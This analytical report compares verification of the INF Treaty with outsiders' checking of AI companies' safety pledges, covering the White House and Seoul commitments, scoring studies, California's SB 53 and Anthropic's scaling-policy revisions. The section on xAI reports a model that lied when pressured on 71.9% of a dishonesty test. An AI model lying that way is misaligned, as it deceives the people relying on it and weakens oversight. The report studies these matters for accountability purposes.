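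The US Army's later Typhon system made Russia's concern more understandable. Typhon can fire Tomahawks from the ground and uses a variant of the Mk-41 launcher, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). This shows that engineers can adapt the launcher this way, but not that they had adapted the ones in Romania, or how long that would have taken.

At a January 2019 meeting in Geneva, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. US officials were right that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly, but an inspection in Romania might have answered Russia's best counter-charge. Because the United States refused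 the exchange, it never found out how much access Russia would have allowed.

### Evidence that one side can't share

In the CFC-11 case, scientists knew that somebody had broken the rules before they knew who. The 9M729 missile clearly belonged to Russia, and the dispute was over what it could do. The United States had gathered the evidence secretly.

Publishing such evidence can make it harder to collect more. Russia might learn from a detailed flight record which satellites or radars had tracked the missile, or that somebody inside the programme had talked, and could then hide its next test better. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. That may be true, but an innocent government would also have asked for details, so outsiders can infer little from the demand.

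A government that can't see the evidence has to judge how reliable the accuser is. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia has broken the treaty, and that the United States would make the accusation 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, through error or because some officials wanted to leave the treaty. After hearing the accusation, the ally should put the chance of a breach at about 56%. If it could examine evidence that cut the chance of a false accusation to 5%, the figure would rise to about 89%. The ally can therefore reasonably remain doubtful even when the accuser is right to be certain. States that used secret intelligence to check compliance with an AI agreement would face the same problem.

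NATO's statements became firmer slowly. In September 2014, the allies urged Russia to preserve the treaty by complying with it fully. In early October 2018, more than four years after the public accusation, NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December 2018, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*, the allies concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty.

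Between those last two statements, Coats gave his account of the tests and President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The allies may have found the new details convincing, or they may have wanted to avoid an open split with the United States once it had decided to leave. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

### Preparing for the treaty to fail

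In December 2017, before the United States left the treaty, the Trump administration announced research into conventional ground-launched missiles of the banned range and economic measures against the makers of Russia's missile. It said it would drop both if Russia complied. The treaty banned production and flight tests but not research, so the United States was hedging without defecting. Congress also ordered a programme to develop a mobile cruise missile and authorised $58 million for defences and other countermeasures.

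The military need was unclear. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, though he thought it could erode other arms control agreements if the United States let it stand. The research was partly meant to pressure Russia, but it also gave Russia grounds to say the United States was preparing to leave the treaty.

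Once the treaty had ended, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until US ones appeared there. This promise, if kept, would have made Russia a conditional cooperator. The United States and its allies rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of them.

In October 2020, Putin proposed mutual inspections to show that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and that US launchers in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles. The United States later said it was willing to discuss such measures, but it broke off talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

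Meanwhile, the United States was developing and deploying missiles that the treaty would have banned. It had designed its new Precision Strike Missile to fly no more than 499 km, just under the treaty's limit, but in October 2021 it tested the missile beyond that distance. In 2024, it sent its Typhon missile launcher to the Philippines for exercises. That July, it agreed to temporarily station a battalion with Tomahawks and a new hypersonic missile in Germany from 2026. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that Putin responded by threatening to end Russia's moratorium.

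Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted the foreign ministry as saying that the conditions for it had vanished. Russia had already used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024, and was now preparing to deploy it in Belarus.

In May 2026, the Pentagon cancelled the planned missile deployment in Germany after a quarrel between Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the war in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that officials also feared Russian retaliation and worried about shrinking missile stocks.

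European governments are now hedging against the United States as well as Russia. Germany had asked to buy Typhon launchers of its own, but Höller (2026) reports in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* that this plan was not working out either. Several European countries are developing missiles together, but *Striking reversal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, projects that those with ranges above 2,000 km will enter service only in the mid-2030s. It recommends fitting boosters to existing naval and air-launched missiles in the meantime so troops can fire them from the ground.

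New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026). Russia had stopped accepting inspections under the treaty in 2023, so each side again has to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other is keeping to the limits.

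### Did the breach end the treaty?

When the treaty ended, NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) said Russia bore "sole responsibility" for its end. A rival explanation is that Russia and the United States both wanted the missiles the treaty banned, partly because China was free to build them, and that Russia's breach gave the United States a reason to leave.

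Russia clearly wanted the missiles the treaty banned. Ivanov had said so in 2007, and officials repeatedly complained that neighbouring countries could have missiles that Russia could not. In *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (2017), Rose, a former US official, gave Congress two further motives: mobile missiles are very hard to find and destroy, and the Russian army may have wanted its own cruise missile because the navy and air force were getting theirs. Russia's desire for the missiles and its violation are hardly competing explanations for the treaty's end, since Russia presumably broke the treaty because it wanted the missile.

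Russia probably had reasons besides China for developing the 9M729. Coats said Russia had designed its new precision missiles to strike important military and economic targets in Europe, and Russia has apparently fired the 9M729 at Ukraine since 2025. Russian officials had also complained about US missile defences in Europe, and in 2007 Putin threatened to leave the treaty over them.

The United States had known about Russia's violation for years, so the violation alone can't explain why it left the treaty when it did. In December 2017, with the missile already deployed, the Trump administration still called the treaty a pillar of international security. Ten months later, Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. According to The Diplomat, the real explanation was probably simpler: John Bolton was by then Trump's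 national security adviser.

Later US deployment decisions also fit the rival explanation. The United States sent Typhon to the Philippines and Australia, within reach of the region where China is the main concern, and then cancelled the deployment to Germany. If its only aim had been to respond to the 9M729, it would have had more reason to put missiles in Europe. This evidence is not conclusive, because the quarrel with Merz and the war in Iran also affected the German decision.

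Russia's breach still mattered a great deal because it gave the United States a legal ground to suspend the treaty and made it much easier for NATO allies to support the withdrawal. If Russia had complied, the United States could still have withdrawn because of China, but it would have had to persuade allies who valued the treaty to give up a ban that was working, so the treaty would probably have lasted longer. NATO was right that Russia broke the ban, but its claim that Russia bore "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end leaves out the American interest in missiles for Asia, which gave the United States less reason to save the treaty.

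## The AI company pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold back any that prove too dangerous. Few of these promises contain numbers, and none gives anyone a right to inspect. The INF Treaty, by contrast, gave the banned missile range in kilometres, and each side could watch the other's test sites from space. To judge whether an AI company has kept its word, outsiders mostly have to compare what it promised with what it published later.

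### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On safety, they promised to red-team their models (have staff and outsiders attack them to find weaknesses) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

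The other four commitments were meant to earn public trust. The companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, study harms to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

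The companies made these commitments "immediately", but the text sets no deadline for acting on them. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, most large models released since then are probably covered. If it moves, a company that stays slightly behind the leader can keep releasing models without having to red-team them or report on them. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed this gap for the companies that signed it.

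Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu AI. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

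Under the Seoul promise, each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each framework to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how the company will stay below them. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't stay below those thresholds.

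The promise not to develop or deploy is weaker than it looks, because another sentence lets the companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they publish the change and their reasons. The promise is in paragraph IV, so a company can argue that it may change even that. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but must still keep them there.

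The companies made these promises to governments and the public, not to one another. A company that kept its word would therefore probably lack the standing to rebuke a rival that didn't, whereas Rom could rebuke Queenie in Gilbert's example. Most of the rebukes have come from academics and campaign groups.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen White House signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator, for example, is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and news reports were not counted.

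Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say how much a company must do to "protect children".

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

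The September group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed anything, because companies that already did red-teaming would have scored well without making a promise.

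| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for marking content is misleading because half the companies received the points without making any models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

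The two figures for protecting weights differ because of Palantir. In the study's text, Palantir scored zero, along with ten other companies, which gives 17%. In its table of scores, Palantir has full marks, which gives 23%. The discrepancy also affects other averages. If Palantir's true score is zero, the September group's average falls from 44.6% to about 43.3%. Either way, companies published less evidence about protecting weights than about anything else they had promised.

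Some scores are generous because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it was also doing something that worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although its use of end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The researchers also rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta counted publishing documents about its models as sharing information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting flaws but received no credit because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

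### When missing evidence counts as a failure

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score zero either because it didn't do what it promised or because it did and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything about their compliance.

Even if companies never claim a safeguard they don't have, a score of 17% doesn't show how many safeguards are in place. It could be 17%, with published evidence of every safeguard in place, or 85%, with published evidence of one in five. In the second case, about 82% of the zeros would belong to companies that had kept their word.

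The problem is worst for the protection of model weights, where scores are lowest. Companies have good reason to say little about how they guard their weights, because a detailed description may help a thief. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that for each of the three indicators on protecting weights, at least one company published evidence. Other companies could presumably disclose as much without much danger.

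Public reporting gives better evidence of a shortfall than the much lower score for protecting weights, because the companies promised to publish. A missing report is therefore a missed commitment, at least if the company had released a model that the commitment covers. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published the results of safety evaluations.

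The study therefore measures how much of its compliance a company can prove in public, and does not show that the average company broke 47% of its promises. The measure is still useful because parties to a shared commitment can rely only on what they can see, and a safeguard that rivals don't know about does not reassure them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a standard report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet each part of it. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments. If every signatory had to publish such a report, missing evidence would be much more informative.

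### Who met the Seoul deadline

Checking whether a company has published a safety framework is easier than checking whether it guards its model weights. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

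A group that campaigns on broken promises has some interest in finding them, so its count needs an independent check. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, lists companies' published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

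The two counts are compatible because they apply different standards at different times. Meta had published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, yet METR did not count it among the companies without a framework in March 2025. The count of ten out of sixteen companies falling short therefore depends partly on judgements about quality. The finding that at least four companies published no framework at all is much harder to dispute.

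The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed at Seoul but still had none, almost 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they haven't defected, though they may be free-riding on other companies' caution.

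| Company | Seoul framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published | C | C |
| Meta | Published | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed, not published | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Published | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed, not published | F | F |

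Seven outside reviewers chose the grades. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might well have given higher grades. But the reviewers' views can't affect the column on Seoul frameworks, and METR's list matches the index on every company in both.

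Like Wang and colleagues' study, the index rewards openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Two of them, Anthropic and Meta, have "substantially implemented" their frameworks according to the index, but for Anthropic at least, this rests on its own survey response. The index is reliable evidence of whether a framework exists, but weaker evidence of whether anyone follows it.

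Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. Mistral promised one at Seoul, and Meta published one even though it also released the weights of its Llama models.

A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what twelve frameworks require, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold, and Anthropic's change,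 in February 2026, was the most prominent.

### xAI's limit on lying

Even a company with a framework may not follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases that the Midas Project found by monitoring companies' policies. The accounts below of xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex, including the companies' replies, come from her article, so they rely on the accuser's own reporting.

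xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, marked the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version that August, six months late.

The August framework contained a rare numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of how often a model lies when pressured to. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

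xAI replied that the limit didn't apply, because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since a programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care how the model answers questions about its beliefs. But the limit was there to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. The rule as she describes it also made no exception for coding.

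xAI's framework was late, and the company then weakened it. It kept the 50% limit but interpreted it as covering fewer models than the wording suggests.

The next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. She calls this an "honesty rate", but she also places it just below the limit, so it must be the share of lies. A score that close to the 50% limit is weak evidence of compliance. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. Companies that set a numerical limit should also say how much room for error they leave.

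### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

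The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

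The timing makes this plausible, but neither the timing nor the jump in the score proves it. The 31.1% is the score of Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think, so some of the difference may come from longer reasoning rather than from a new model.

But Google's first reply is weak even if it is accurate. Google's rule depends on how much performance improves, not on which underlying model it uses, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. The second reply is better because, if Google did carry out further evaluations, it may have kept a promise to evaluate, although nobody outside the company can check the results.

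This case is best classified as disputed. If Gallagher's inference is right, it was also silent, because Google told users nothing about the new model and, when asked, pointed to tests of an older one.

### OpenAI's reading of its own rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

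In the introduction to its safety report on the model, OpenAI says that it is "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it concedes that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure.

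Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Companies sometimes draft rules badly, and OpenAI may sincerely have meant what it now says it meant. But if, on its reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure reliably, OpenAI may never have to conclude that they are required, however capable its models become. A careful company would have applied the safeguards until it could measure the ability, or rewritten the rule before the release.

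OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own report, so this was not a silent breach. The case is disputed. If OpenAI applies the same interpretation of the commitment to later models, it will also have diluted the commitment.

### Twenty per cent of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, OpenAI separately promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research over the next four years. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment for this research.

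Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He didn't say how much compute the team had received, and OpenAI has published no accounting of it.

To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to alignment research. The wording also allows the promised share to shrink as the company grows. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, doubled that every year and set aside 20 units each year, alignment research would get 20% of the company's compute in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. Over the four years this comes to about 5% of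 the total, much less than many readers would take "20%" to mean.

Leike's complaint suggests that the team received less compute than promised, but a team can struggle for compute in some months and still receive its full share over four years. If OpenAI did fall short, it did not announce it. The promise runs until July 2027, so the company could still publish the figures.

### Detection from public documents

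Critics found the first three problems by comparing a company's rule with what it released, or one document with another. The problem with Grok Code Fast 1 could have been detected almost immediately, because anyone who knew the 50% limit and the score of 71.9% could see the conflict. OpenAI's compute promise is more than three years old, and the public still can't tell whether the company is keeping it.

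Reading what a company publishes can reveal a broken commitment only when it includes both a clear rule and a result to compare with it. The same score would not have violated xAI's commitment if the company had only promised to "take honesty into account", and nobody would have noticed the violation if xAI had set the limit but kept the score private. This method mostly catches companies that are relatively precise and open, which gives other companies a reason to stay vague.

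Scores like those of Wang and colleagues have the opposite effect, because a company loses points for whatever it doesn't disclose. The two methods work better together, because a company judged only on contradictions would be safest publishing nothing, and one judged only on the number of documents it publishes could score well by publishing a framework and ignoring it.

Readers also need the earlier wording to spot dilution, but Wang and colleagues found that companies often take old documents off their websites or bury them several pages deep. This makes the Midas Project's tracking of changes to companies' policies more useful.

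False accusations are also likely. Google may have done the evaluations it says it did, and been accused of skipping them because it didn't publish them. An innocent company can usually clear itself by disclosing more, as long as the disclosure doesn't reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. If a company could easily do this and doesn't, outsiders can reasonably become more suspicious.

Reading public documents cannot settle what an ambiguous rule means. In the OpenAI case, both sides read the same text and disagreed about its meaning. Gallagher points out that no independent body can decide such a dispute before a model is released.

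### What the law now enforces

The White House and Seoul commitments carry no penalties. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, sets penalties for breaking some of the same promises. According to Gallagher, it requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and companies that don't can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

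Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own published rules now also breaks the law. Google's Deep Think update and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out the month after the law took effect. If the state took action over either one, a court might have to decide whether "ambiguous" is a good defence, but the model would already be in use by then.

The maximum fine is small for the largest companies. Gallagher cites a figure for Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 of close to $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even if detection were certain, a company of that size would gain more from releasing an important model a day early than it would lose to the $1 million fine. Several violations would cost more, and an official finding would also damage a company's reputation and perhaps help people who sue it. For now, those consequences are probably a stronger deterrent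 than the fine.

SB 53 also lets each company largely decide what its framework contains. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their promises, this gives every company a reason to promise less. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it shortly before it took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because it requires so little.

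She takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants to minimise its legal duties. It may be ordinary caution, since few lawyers would advise a company to make its ambitions legally binding when its competitors haven't. Whatever the motive, the effect is the same, and other companies can do this too.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued that the law's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write them, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could decide what a framework must contain and what an ambiguous rule means. It would also have made OpenAI's defence harder to use, since OpenAI would not have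 written the rule it was interpreting.

The Future of Life Institute explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is not legally binding, but that a company can follow it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and formal standards will not replace the Code until August 2027 at the earliest. A company that signs the Code and ignores it loses the simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

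Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show its compliance with the Act in some other way. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. The Code imposes duties similar to those in SB 53, according to Gallagher, so Mistral's signature may allow European regulators to press it for the framework that it promised at Seoul and never published.

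These laws may also weaken the White House commitments, which the companies intended to keep only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The commitments don't specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on safety frameworks would end a promise to protect model weights. No federal law has replaced them, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. A company that wanted to drop its 2023 promises could cite California's law, and nobody has the authority to rule that the law doesn't release it.

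## Anthropic's pause pledge and clauses that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its best-known safety promise, made in September 2023, to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, the world may end up less safe. Critics had asked whether xAI, Google and OpenAI broke their own rules. Anthropic changed its rule before it had to apply it, which raises the different question of how much the promise had constrained the company.

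### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. ASL-2 covered then-current models, such as Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would make catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, substantially more likely, or show early signs that it could copy itself and act without human help.

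Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and also each time their effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point. A model that stayed just under the trigger at one test would therefore still be short of the danger point at the next. If a model set off the trigger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the test was too cautious or put the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

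The policy gave almost no weight to rivals' behaviour. According to a footnote, the catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose such a risk. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable part.

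### How the exception grew

The 2023 policy's one exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its case as far as possible.

The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception from a rogue state to an ordinary competitor, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would press the US government to regulate.

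Readers could easily miss the wider exception because it was in a footnote. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves it out of what the company considers the most notable changes of October 2024. The exception diluted the pledge, because Anthropic was now committed to less while the pledge kept its name and its main promise sounded as firm as before. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described that promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and called the safeguards it listed "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

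Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be right, and the company recorded the change openly. But because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it began to apply, people are likely to wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

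### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Version 3.0, 2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." They include protecting the most capable models against theft by states, which the previous version required Anthropic itself to do once a model reached the policy's highest threshold for AI research ability.

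Regardless of what its competitors do, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and maintain a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It has withdrawn its promises of stronger safeguards in the future and its promise to pause if they aren't ready. Williams and Freund point out that it has not lowered any safeguard already in use.

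A promise to delay survives only in an appendix on competitors. The table compares its terms with the earlier exceptions.

| Version | Situation | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| October 2024 | A rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards |
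| February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| February 2026 | All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Matches them, and delays if necessary |
| February 2026 | One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

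The first of the 2026 clauses applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, but the duty ends if Anthropic merely stops believing that its lead is significant. Doubting a lead is usually easier than proving one for a company that wants to resume development.

The new policy does require Anthropic to announce when rivals' behaviour has influenced a decision. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its risk report must compare their safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. These requirements are a stronger check than a footnote that a company can invoke at will.

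Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This doesn't oblige the company to pause, and it was already free to do so. Anthropic describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's announcement (2026) made three main arguments for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards that future models would need. The research institute RAND says that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable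 state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy itself says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

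Anthropic is hedging, and the shared effort loses a company that might have held back. It is also hedging early, since it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

But the argument about rivals doesn't fully explain the change. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used that exception when needed.

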